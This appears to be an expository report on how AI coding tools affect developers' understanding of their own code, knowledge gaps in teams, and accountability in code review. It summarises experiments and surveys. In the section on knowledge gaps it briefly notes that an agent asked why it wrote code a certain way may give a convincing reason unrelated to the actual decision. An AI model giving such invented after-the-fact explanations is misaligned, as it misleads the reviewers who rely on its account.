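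They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. In code review, this would measure how many mistakes reviewers miss, which approval rates can't. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A team could avoid some of that loss of trust by telling reviewers that it plants errors and revealing each one after the review. It would also have to make sure that nobody merges the planted errors.

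## How well do developers understand code that AI wrote for them?

Developers understand code they produced with an LLM less well than code they wrote themselves, but better than code they have never seen. In the experiment that tested this most directly, the loss of understanding was small on average and larger among people who left most of the work to the LLM. Other experiments have found anything from a large loss to no clear loss. This matters for code review because even careful reviewers often have to ask the author why a change looks the way it does, and some authors can no longer explain it.

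### What it means to understand code

Someone who understands a piece of code has a mental model of its parts and how they work together. They use this model to predict what the code will do, repair it when it fails and extend it, and how good the model has to be depends on the task. A developer at the online shop may understand the function that deletes addresses well enough to rename it, but not well enough to predict that old invoices will print without an address. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) therefore follows the researcher Wyrich in judging comprehension relative to what the developer is trying to do.

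Researchers can't observe a mental model, so they set tasks that require one. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, had programmers predict the exact output of ten small programs. Other researchers ask people to recall what the code contains, explain what a passage is for, draw how the parts connect, find an error or add a feature. These tasks don't all measure the same thing. Someone can remember a function's name without knowing what it does, or find a bug in code they hadn't seen before.

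Finishing a programming task with AI doesn't show that a developer understands the code. Before AI, finishing a task was a fair sign of understanding, because it was hard to change a program correctly without understanding the relevant part. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) sorted ten experienced developers who used a coding agent by how many tests their code passed and how well they understood it. All four combinations of high and low occurred, including high test results with low understanding.

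Before AI, researchers rarely tested people on their own code. Oertel and colleagues found no such tests among the 95 comprehension experiments in a review, although some programming teachers do quiz students on their own programs. It seemed safe to assume that people understood code they had written. To write a function that removes an address, a developer has to find out how the database stores addresses, choose between deleting and archiving, and probably try a version that fails, correcting their understanding after each failure. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process in larger programs, where developers find the relevant code, inspect what surrounds it and revise their ideas as they go. Someone who accepts finished code can skip most of this process.

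### Finding errors in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues gave 35 people, from students to professional developers, three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task alone and another with an LLM chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers assigned tasks to these conditions partly at random. Solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. Participants did not know that a test of their understanding would follow, since they might otherwise have studied the code more closely than usual.

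The experimenter then planted four errors, known as mutations, in each of the participant's two programs, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The mutations, such as adding one to a number or reversing a condition, made the code misbehave but still let it compile. The delivery bug in the online shop is a similar error. Participants saw the task description beside the code and had to find the mutations without an LLM or any other help.

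| Result | Self-written code | Code written with the LLM | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching (mean) | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per mutation found (adjusted) | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found mutations that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

Participants searched self-written code 20% faster than LLM-assisted code and found 11% more mutations in the self-written code. Oertel and colleagues tested statistical significance only for the time per mutation, which combines these two measures, and adjusted it for factors such as experience and task order. Self-written code took 21.7% less time per mutation than LLM-assisted code. That result is only just significant (p = 0.043, where the usual limit is 0.05), and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 38%. The advantage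 of LLM-assisted code over unseen code was much clearer, at 52.3% (p < 0.001), so people do learn a good deal about code by prompting for it and fitting it into a program.

The LLM also saved time. Participants needed about 14 and a half minutes for a task with it and nearly 25 minutes without it, although searching for errors took half a minute longer in the LLM-assisted code. But they missed 28 of the 140 mutations in that code, compared with 16 of 140 in code they wrote without it.

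Much of the difference may come from memory. Participants found about 76% of the mutations in self-written code and 72% in LLM-assisted code, not counting those they said they had found by remembering the original code. This calculation is rough because people can't always tell remembering from reasoning, and the mutations they remembered may have been the easy ones. Memory is still useful, though. A developer who remembers writing "at least 50" will notice when the code has "more than 50" instead, while one who has to reason it out needs to know the delivery rule. The participants had the rules in front of them, but developers often don't.

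Search speed also varied with how participants used the LLM. In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues measured reliance by the share of the final code that came from the LLM, and lack of engagement by how much of the task description participants had copied into their prompts. Both were associated with significantly slower searches, and participants who did both were slower than the two effects combined would predict. Participants chose how to use the LLM, though, so those who copied everything may have been less interested from the start. Ten participants, including one who described their check as "tests pass, zap, done," said they had checked the generated code only superficially.

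Some participants noticed that they understood the LLM-assisted code less well. Before searching for mutations, 12 of 33 rated their understanding of the self-written code higher, three rated the LLM-assisted code higher, and 18 rated both the same. People who gave higher ratings also tended to find mutations faster, which suggests the ratings partly reflected actual understanding.

The experiment tested a weak tool on small tasks. Each task required only one Java method (a function), and the search took place in the same session. The LLM was Qwen3-32B, a small model that the researchers ran themselves with its reasoning mode switched off. When given only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials, so participants had to step in and probably learned something by doing so. A current coding agent would leave them less to correct, which could make the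 loss larger. Oertel and colleagues point out that the loss could also be smaller if a better model writes code closer to what developers expect.

### Learning a new library

Developers who use AI while learning something new may also learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers solve two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used. A library is ready-made code for use in other programs, and Trio helps a program do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz covered the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

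Developers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was statistically significant and was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned more, even though four of the 26 didn't finish the second task.

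The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
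| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. This suggests that using AI doesn't have to reduce learning, and that people who hand over the work lose far more than the overall average implies. But the groups are tiny, and the most successful one had only two people. Participants also chose how they worked, so curious developers may both ask more questions and do better on quizzes.

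### Why the experiments disagree

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well students understood their own programs, rather than a library. They had 54 students build a web page for a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used a coding agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users produced more accurate programs in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

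All the students then had to add features to their programs with only the chatbot. The agent users did slightly better because they started with better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that head start. The better code made up for their weaker understanding, so a manager looking only at the finished feature would hardly have noticed a problem.

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues found a smaller loss of understanding among 69 students, researchers and professional developers. Each participant did one task with any AI tools they liked and one without. The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without. A separate LLM then generated questions about each person's code, such as where the program calculates the length of a game. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. Part of this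 difference may be because participants finished more of the program with AI, which gave the LLM more to ask about.

Two studies found no clear loss of understanding among students who used AI. Qiao and colleagues had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar sports application, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. The students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it, but they understood the application about equally well both times. In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 21 students added user registration to an online shop with nearly 250 files of code, some using ChatGPT and some not. The two groups then did about equally well at drawing how the parts of the program connect and answering questions about it.

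| Experiment | What the test was about | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Own short programs | 80% | 88.5% |
| Shen and Tamkin | A new library | 50% | 67% |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Own programs and additions | 87.5% (median) | 100% (median) |
| Qiao and colleagues | An unfamiliar codebase | 48% | 52% |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | An unfamiliar codebase | 59% | 62% |

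People scored lower with AI in all five. The last two differences could easily be chance, but those studies were also too small to rule out a real loss. The spread of individual scores in the experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues suggests that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 20, a range that includes the loss Shen and Tamkin found. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, everyone already knew the application somewhat before they used Copilot, which should have raised their scores and may have hidden a loss.

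A loss of understanding is also harder to detect in an unfamiliar codebase. Writing code mainly helps people understand the part they write, which can be all of a new program but is only a small addition to an existing application with thousands of lines by somebody else. Even without AI, the students tested by Qiao and colleagues scored only 52%, so they had little understanding to lose. Struggling without AI doesn't necessarily teach people much, either. Only four of the ten students who had to add registration to the shop without ChatGPT managed it.

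The average for an AI group also depends on how many of its members delegate the work and how many ask questions. Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their participants into three types. Eight "AI-steered" developers, who let AI do the planning or struggled without it, scored 36% on comprehension. Ten "understanding-gated" developers, who worked out a plan first and used AI mainly to carry it out, scored 76%. Three "self-sufficient" developers, who needed no AI, scored 73%. This comparison is partly circular as evidence that reliance on AI reduces understanding, because the researchers used the quality of participants' drawings to help define the types, and those drawings also count towards the comprehension score. The types also include people who had no AI during the study.

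What people did on screen is better evidence. Qiao and colleagues found that participants in the top half for comprehension went back to look at the code an average of 10.8 times after writing or inserting some of it, compared with 2.3 times for those in the bottom half. The lower-scoring half spent 24.0% of the session reading Copilot's answers, and the higher-scoring half spent 8.2%. Better programmers may check more, so this doesn't prove that checking improves understanding.

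Among the agent users in the game experiment, the seven who accepted the agent's changes file by file got 77.7% of the comprehension questions right, while the six who let changes through automatically got 61.5%. But according to Balepur and colleagues, even the more careful users scored below the average of the students who had to write the code. The more careful users also knew somewhat more about web programming beforehand, so reviewing may explain only part of their advantage over the other agent users.

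Most of these tests took place minutes after the programming, when people still remember what they typed. Some also hid the code, which makes memory count for more. Balepur and colleagues showed only selected snippets, whereas Martin-Lopez and colleagues let participants look at their programs while answering, which may partly explain why they found a smaller loss. Bergh (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students twice. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 41% on recall straight after the task, against 53% for the others. Two days later the ChatGPT users scored 39%, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot. None of these experiments tested people months later, when a colleague is likely to ask about the code. By then developers will also have forgotten much of the code they wrote themselves, and the gap may have narrowed.

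AI can even improve learning. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), students with ChatGPT did significantly better on questions about programming concepts after one assignment, with no significant difference after another. Outside programming, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who had studied with AI did better on a test, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Across several such experiments compared in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), gains were concentrated among people who had AI explain concepts, and losses among people who asked it for solutions. Unlike students who are told to study, developers who are told to finish a feature have a reason to ask for code rather than explanations.

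### Can understanding wait until someone needs it?

Developers can ask an AI to explain code when they need to understand it. If that takes a minute, studying every change in advance seems wasteful, since much code never causes trouble and developers forget the code they write anyway. One student in the study by Balepur and colleagues asked what the point of learning it all was "when the AI can build it out for you".

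The experiments don't refute this objection, because they mostly took the AI away before testing people. In the study by Alakmeh and colleagues, four of the five AI-steered developers who had ChatGPT finished the first task, but none of them could finish a similar one without it. This dependence is a serious weakness if AI is unavailable during an outage or forbidden for confidential work, but otherwise developers may never have to work without it. Some results even support the objection. In the experiment by Shen and Tamkin, the two developers who had AI write the code and then asked about it got the best quiz scores. Participants tested by Oertel and colleagues found two thirds of the mutations in code they hadn't seen before in about four minutes, without any explanation.

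But developers may still not understand code after an AI explains it to them. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, six of the students building the game asked the agent to explain the codebase. They answered 63.5% of the comprehension questions correctly, the lowest average among the four ways of prompting in the study, although they knew slightly more about web programming beforehand than the other students. This group was very small, and they may have asked because they were already lost. Three participants in the study by Qiao and colleagues complained that Copilot dealt with the code it was changing but not how that code fitted into the rest of the application. These were older tools, and a current agent that can search the whole codebase should give better explanations.

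A fairer test would compare how well people who wrote the code and people who only accepted it can repair and extend the program, with everyone allowed to use a current AI. None of these studies did this. If both groups did equally well, the loss of understanding would matter much less for that kind of work.

Even then, a developer has to know that there is something to ask, and she has less reason to wonder when the code passes its tests than when she sees an error message. At the online shop, a current agent could probably find within seconds that the invoices also use a customer's address. Someone who has worked on the invoices is likely to ask about this, while someone who has only seen the new function and its passing test may not. Asking later works well enough for mistakes that the team can undo. An AI may well explain what went wrong when the accountant finds the blank invoice, but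 the address is already gone by then.

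## How do knowledge gaps arise in teams of people and AI agents?

When people and coding agents both produce or review changes, a knowledge gap at one step tends to cause another at the next. The agent writes code without knowing the team's unwritten rules. The developer submits it without reading it closely, so the reviewer can't find out why it was written that way. After enough changes like this, the team no longer knows who understands which part of its software. Most of the evidence for these gaps comes from developers' accounts of their own work, and nobody has measured how large the gaps are across whole teams.

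### How one gap leads to the next

Suppose only two developers know the online shop's rule never to delete addresses, and neither has written it down. A new colleague might hear about it over lunch, but a coding agent has only written information to work from. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who build agents for software engineering (SE). One interviewee often has to ask a colleague why a piece of code looks the way it does, "but the model has no way to ask." Giving the agent more of the codebase didn't solve this, and sometimes made the relevant information harder to find. AI reviewers have the same problem. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 32% of developers said that, at least half the time, they encountered AI feedback that was wrong because the AI lacked unwritten project knowledge.

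The agent fills the gap with an assumption and deletes the address, and the author may not notice that there was a choice. Some authors hardly read the agent's code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a practitioner who watches the agent work and sometimes checks key parts, but admits that "most code I don't read." One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had not written any code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines.

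The reviewer then asks why the function doesn't archive the address. The author never made that decision, so she asks the agent, which may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Even a careful author may leave the reviewer without the context they need. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) points out that a developer may correct an agent's misunderstandings, add constraints and reject a design, but the reviewer sees only the final code and has to infer the reasoning behind it.

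*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Of the 225 who answered an open question about approval, 158 found AI-written pull requests harder to approve than human-written ones. Among these, 40.5% mentioned missing project context, and 29.7% mentioned unclear intent or doubts about whether the author understood the change. Yet when checking complicated logic, fewer reviewers request clarification on AI-written changes (50.0%) than on human-written ones (70.9%), perhaps because they expect less from the answer.

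Descriptions that contradict the code are a smaller problem. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches in only 1.7% of agents' pull requests. But an accurate description can still leave out the reason for a change.

A year later, a colleague asks whether it is safe to delete old customer data. The project's records list the author and reviewer of the address function, but neither can tell her. Psychologists call a group's shared knowledge of who knows what its transactive memory. People maintain it by consulting one another, so a team that asks an AI instead might lose it. The team also can't tell the next agent about the address rule once everyone has forgotten it.

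This last step is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri et al., 2026) surveyed 152 software professionals who use AI. Greater AI adoption was associated with more knowledge-sharing between colleagues, which in turn was associated with less fragmented knowledge in the team. A single survey can't show what caused what, and people who like consulting colleagues may also be quick to adopt AI. Still, AI doesn't generally seem to stop developers from talking to each other.

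Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 62% said their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. They were more evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. One explanation is that reviewers can learn about the codebase just by reading the code, whereas mentoring requires an author who learns from their comments.

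### Counting who could leave

A team can lose knowledge of its code while its records of who wrote and reviewed that code stay the same. In an invented example, a team has five developers and five components of equal size. Each developer wrote one component and carefully reviewed another, so two people understand each component. Coding agents then rewrite all five. The same people submit and approve the new versions, but only three of the submitters study the code, and none of the reviewers read it.

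| Component | Author | Reviewer | Who understands the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Ana | Ben | Ana |
| Addresses | Ben | Carla | Nobody |
| Invoices | Carla | David | Carla |
| Delivery | David | Elif | Nobody |
| Payments | Elif | Ana | Elif |

Before the rewrite, any one developer could leave and somebody would still understand every component. If two left, only five of the ten possible pairs would leave a component that nobody understood, such as Ana and Ben for the checkout. After the rewrite, two of the components have nobody who understands them, even if everyone stays. Only one developer understands each of the other three, so a single departure could leave another component that nobody understands.

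Teams sometimes measure this risk with the truck factor, the number of developers who would have to leave before a project was in serious trouble. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes a common way of estimating it. Software uses authorship records to identify the experts on each file, then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, and keeps removing developers this way until more than half of the files have no expert. The shop's truck factor is three both before and after the rewrite if only authors count as experts, but it falls from four to one if everyone who understands a component counts.

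Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that AI-written code makes all such measures meaningless, because merging an agent's work no longer shows that anyone understands it. Wheeler adds that no adjustment to the authorship records could fix this, because they don't contain the missing information. This conclusion is too strong. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people searched code they had written themselves only about 20% faster than code they had produced with an LLM, so a developer's name on a change is still some evidence that they know the code. It is weaker evidence than it used to be, and how much weaker depends on how the developer works.

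Wheeler presents no new data but makes a testable prediction. Teams with a high truck factor but little real understanding should have trouble resolving incidents that the truck factor would not predict.

The example exaggerates the loss, since developers who knew the old components would still recognise much of the new ones. Knowledge was also concentrated in a few people before coding agents existed. Wheeler cites a 2016 study by Avelino and colleagues that found a truck factor of two or less in about two thirds of 133 popular software projects.

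### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that got stuck in the eighth week of a course, when simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

Developers call the extra work that messy code causes technical debt because, like a loan with interest, a shortcut saves time now but slows later changes. Storey adds cognitive debt, the loss of a team's shared understanding of its software, and intent debt, the lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons.

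| Debt | Where it lies | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | Two parts of the program calculate delivery separately |
| Cognitive | In people | Nobody remembers that invoices look up addresses |
| Intent | In documents, tests and other records | No document explains why the team archives addresses |

Each debt can increase the others. A newcomer who finds no recorded reason for archiving addresses will struggle to understand the program accurately. Without that understanding, she can't record the reason for the next developer, and she may add a second, conflicting way of removing addresses. That makes the code messier and harder for everyone to understand.

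These debts need different repairs. A team can tidy its code later, and it can rebuild its understanding by going through the code together. But if the only person who knew the reason for a decision has left, that reason may be lost permanently. In Storey's view, nobody has to understand the whole system as long as the team collectively understands enough to change it safely.

Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, by restructuring code and writing tests, but to increase cognitive and intent debt. The reduction in technical debt is uncertain, since code became more complex in the open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The student team is only an anecdote, and students in a hurry also forgot their reasons before AI. Storey's model is more useful for diagnosing a team's problem than for predicting how often it occurs.

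### What practitioners report

In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, including Storey, looked for signs of lost understanding in what developers publish about their work. They searched Google and platforms such as LinkedIn, Medium and Reddit between May and September 2026, followed references, and had Claude Fable 5.1 suggest further sources. Of 135 candidates, 92 met their selection criteria. They scored these out of ten on five criteria, including the author's expertise and the evidence provided, and kept the 76 that scored at least five. Most were articles by practitioners (58) or companies (11). The researchers then split the sources into short statements and grouped these into themes.

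Practitioners say teams lose understanding partly because agents produce code faster than a team can absorb it. Under deadlines, developers have an incentive to accept the code and move on, and reviewers scrutinize code less when it looks polished. Review used to be a conversation between developers, but it becomes a check on the output. One practitioner points out that a departing engineer leaves behind notes, messages and colleagues who remember things, while what an agent worked out during a session is lost when the session ends.

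A team's loss of understanding can stay hidden as long as the code works. It shows when developers can't explain code they merged, avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, or add features easily but struggle to fix a function written six months ago. Some practitioners suggest tracking how long the team takes to recover from failures, or how often it reverts a change because nobody understood the edge cases. These measures are indirect, since an outage can also last longer because the fault is harder to fix.

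The proposed remedies include keeping changes small enough to review in one sitting, recording reasons, rotating reviewers and programming in pairs. Some teams would also require an author to explain a change before merging it. One practitioner proposes a quarterly audit of files that change often and contain AI-written code, to check whether two engineers can explain each one. Another describes an agent that quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the answers are good enough.

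In their review, Tavantzis and colleagues collect ideas and experiences and deliberately don't report how often each one came up. Their search terms included "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so they mostly found people who already saw a problem. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey popularized "cognitive debt". The researchers excluded articles that merely restated the post, but many of the remaining authors had probably read it. The review also doesn't test whether the remedies work.

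### Debt taken on knowingly

Lyu and colleagues found developers who knew that they didn't understand their code. They interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations between February and May 2026 and then surveyed 80 others. All of them built coding agents, and 18 of the 20 interviewees also used such agents in their daily work, so they should know the agents' weaknesses better than most.

One interviewee said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but saw no choice but to keep going. Another said they ran the code, moved on if it worked, and later had no idea where to begin when it needed restructuring. A third said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them.

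The debt can still build up unnoticed, as some practitioners say, because an author may know that he hasn't read a change while the colleagues who rely on him assume that he has. In the five-component example, Ben knows that he doesn't understand the new address component, but Carla, who approved it, may believe that he does.

Some interviewees dealt with the debt by having an AI agent find and fix bugs as they appeared, then rerunning the team's tests. Only 53.9% of survey respondents considered this effective. More (67.1%) favoured what Lyu and colleagues call regenerative software, in which a team keeps its specifications and tests and has AI rebuild the code when necessary. Both approaches scored lower than most practices for other problems, such as turning recurring project knowledge into written instructions for agents, which 83.8% approved of. Three quarters of the interviewees worked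 at large technology companies, so the study can't show how common it is elsewhere to accept code without understanding it.

### One name, several meanings

Lyu and colleagues use the term comprehension debt only for understanding that people have knowingly put off. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits the term to Jason Gorman and uses it for any growing gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know. That is close to what Storey calls cognitive debt, but Storey uses comprehension debt for the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and what they understand. Oertel and colleagues apply cognitive debt to one person and one task, so a developer can have it for code she has forgotten or never seen. For Tavantzis and colleagues, either an individual or a team can have it.

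The differences affect which cases count as debt. In the five-component example, nobody understands the new address component, so Ahmad would call that gap comprehension debt. Only Ana understands the checkout, which makes it a knowledge silo. Ahmad treats silos as a separate problem because the team still has the knowledge, but Storey lists dependence on one person among the signs of cognitive debt. Surveys using the two definitions could therefore report very different amounts of debt in the same team.

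The amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of understanding. As *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out, people who delegate a lot to AI can keep the debt low by checking and explaining the results, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot of it.

### An old problem, and AI as the remedy

Knowledge gaps in software development predate AI. Storey cites a 1988 field study by Curtis and colleagues, who observed that no one developer understands all of a large system. Programmers have also long used libraries they didn't fully understand and copied solutions from the internet. Storey acknowledges this but argues that the gaps now grow faster and are harder to notice.

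One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a machine. Programmers distrusted compilers at first and wanted to check the machine code, but most eventually stopped working with it. The comparison is limited because source code already specifies what the program should do. A request to "let customers delete an address" doesn't specify what should happen to old invoices, so the agent has to decide, and its decision appears only in the code. If teams wrote specifications that answered such questions, they would have less reason to read the code.

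In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can produce explanations, summaries and up-to-date documentation whenever someone merges a change, and that this spreads knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's comments. Monperrus concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations that pass on unwritten knowledge, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to compensate.

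Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students working on software projects. Some students had AI explain code to them, and one rewrote AI-generated code until it made sense before using it. Others accepted code that worked and then couldn't change it a few weeks later. The diaries don't measure how well anyone understood the code, but they suggest that AI can either widen or narrow knowledge gaps.

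AI could leave better records than people do. A developer who compares two designs in her head leaves no record, but if she discusses them with an agent, the team could keep the text of the conversation. Documentation that AI writes afterwards is less promising. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues on files that give agents background on a project. Agents completed fewer tasks with files written by an LLM and more with files written by developers, though both differences were small. Developers may have included things that an LLM couldn't work out from the code, but the readers in this experiment were agents, not people.

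At the online shop, an agent could read the whole program and correctly document that invoices depend on saved addresses. But the team might also archive addresses because it promised its accountant to keep them for ten years. If nobody wrote that down, the agent can only guess why the team archives them.

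## What happens to a team's accountability when an LLM reviews its code?

A code author and the colleague who approves the change both tend to feel answerable for it, but when an LLM replaces the colleague, authors say that they alone are responsible. This finding comes from two small studies with the same lead researcher, and no independent team appears to have repeated either. Neither study measured whether the code got worse. Participants also praised the LLM's comments, and some wanted it to review first and a colleague second.

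### How accountability works

A reviewer at the online shop may know that the team never deletes addresses and still approve a function that deletes one, because checking is tedious and she doesn't expect anyone to ask her about it. Accountability gives her a reason to check. *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) draws on psychology and organisation research to describe how accountability works. Members of a group expect to explain how their work measures up to the group's standards. An audience judges the explanation and can reward or sanction them.

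In code review, one standard might be that old invoices must keep their addresses. The author accounts for the change in its description and in replies to comments. The reviewer is the audience, and can reject the change, or approve it and trust the author less next time. If one of these parts is missing, the others achieve little. For example, a reviewer can't hold anyone to the invoice rule without knowing it, and authors have no reason to prepare answers if they expect no questions.

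Formal accountability comes from an organisation's rules, such as coding standards, performance reviews and promotions, while informal accountability comes from what colleagues expect of one another. Informal rewards include favours and public recognition, and informal sanctions include a worse reputation and fewer opportunities within the group. Code review involves both kinds of accountability, since a company can require an approval but can't make the reviewer care about it. Alami and colleagues study felt accountability, a person's own sense of being answerable, which can be weak even if the rules clearly name that person as responsible.

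Accountability doesn't always lead to better decisions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that people who expect to justify themselves often choose whatever is easiest to defend to their audience. People who learn that they are accountable only after they have acted tend to make excuses for what they did. An author who expects questions may look up how invoices use addresses before submitting the change, or may just copy whatever the reviewer approved last time.

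### Why careful review doesn't pay the reviewer

A careful review benefits the whole team, but one person does the work. Suppose it takes the reviewer 3 points of effort and saves each of the five team members, including her, 1 point of trouble. The team gains 5 − 3 = 2 points, but the reviewer loses 3 − 1 = 2 points. This is a public-good problem, because people benefit whether or not they contribute.

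Taking turns doesn't solve it. If each of the five has one change to review, the reviewer's result depends on what she and the others do:

| What the other four do | She reviews carefully | She skims |
|---|---|---|
| Review carefully | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 |
| Skim | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |

Skimming leaves her 2 points better off either way. But if all five reason like this, each ends up with 0 points instead of 2.

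Reputation can change her decision. Suppose colleagues who catch her skimming think less of her, and she loses 6 points as a result. If they would catch her half the time, she loses 3 points on average, more than the 2 she gains by skimming, so she reviews carefully. If they would catch her only a quarter of the time, she loses 1.5 points on average and is again better off skimming. Pride affects her even when nobody finds out. If skimming bothers her enough to take away another point, her average loss rises to 2.5 points and she reviews carefully.

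If an AI reviewer catches some of the problems that she would have found, her careful review might save each member only 0.8 points. The team would still gain 5 × 0.8 − 3 = 1 point, but she would now lose 2.2 points, so she needs a stronger reason to bother. Colleagues may also blame the AI reviewer instead of her when something goes wrong, which weakens her reason to review carefully. If the AI reviewer is so good that her review saves each member less than 0.6 points, the team loses more than it gains from the review and she is right to skim, so a drop in careful reviewing isn't always a failure of accountability.

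The numbers are invented, but Alami and colleagues cite research on such dilemmas in which people acted less selfishly when they were accountable to others. They also cite a simulation by Kitagawa and colleagues that treats review as a snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other dug, but would dig alone rather than stay stuck. A reviewer is in a similar position if a mistake would cause her serious trouble, such as having to repair the invoices herself. She will review the change carefully if nobody else does, but would rather leave it to somebody else. An AI review may make her think somebody else has already done it.

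### What makes developers feel accountable

For the first part of their study, Alami and colleagues interviewed 16 software engineers between October 2023 and January 2024. Twelve of these interviews came from an earlier project on accountability, and the researchers analysed them afresh. They avoided asking directly about motives such as pride, so as not to suggest the answers. They identified four motives, which they call intrinsic drivers:

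| Driver | Meaning | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Personal standards | Aiming higher than the team requires | An engineer feels bad if someone calls her work subpar |
| Professional integrity | Doing the right thing even if nobody enforces it | An engineer keeps code clean so that newcomers can understand it, although "senior management just wants results" |
| Pride in code quality | Satisfaction from good work | An engineer who has written good code feels happy and wants to write more |
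| Professional reputation | Wanting to be known for good work | An engineer doesn't want to rank in the bottom fifth of the team if the company cuts jobs |

Reputation doesn't fit this list well, because it depends on what other people think. One interviewee also expected a good reputation to raise her salary eventually, so intrinsic drivers and ordinary incentives aren't clearly separate. If the other three drivers work without an audience, as they should in principle, an author whose only reviewer is an LLM loses just one of four reasons to write good code.

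Developers may also take less pride in code that an agent wrote. This would fit the survey by Newman and colleagues, in which 31% of respondents agreed and 12% disagreed that authors now take comments on their code less personally.

### From individual to collective accountability

People may describe themselves too favourably in interviews, so the researchers also wanted to watch developers review code together. In February 2024, they held four online focus groups of five or six people, 23 in all. They recruited the participants on the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $60 each. Each group met for two hours and spent the first hour on peer review.

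Participants took on assigned roles and discussed short Python programs that Alami had written. In the first group, junior developers reviewed their seniors' code. In the second, outsiders could see the reviews. The third consisted of several teams whose code depended on one another's, and the fourth reviewed more complicated code. Everyone prepared their comments beforehand.

From the interviews and these sessions, Alami and colleagues derived a process with five stages:

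1. Individual accountability: while writing the code, the author feels answerable for it, partly because of the four drivers.
2. Peer review: colleagues examine the code and comment on it.
3. Self-regulation: the author holds back pride and tries not to get defensive. One participant saw corrections as a chance to write better code next time and not as a challenge to his integrity.
4. Social validation: authors and reviewers show what they know and look for recognition. One participant said that finding something others had missed improves their impression of him.
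5. Collective accountability: author and reviewers all regard themselves as answerable for the change. One participant said that after approving something, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author."

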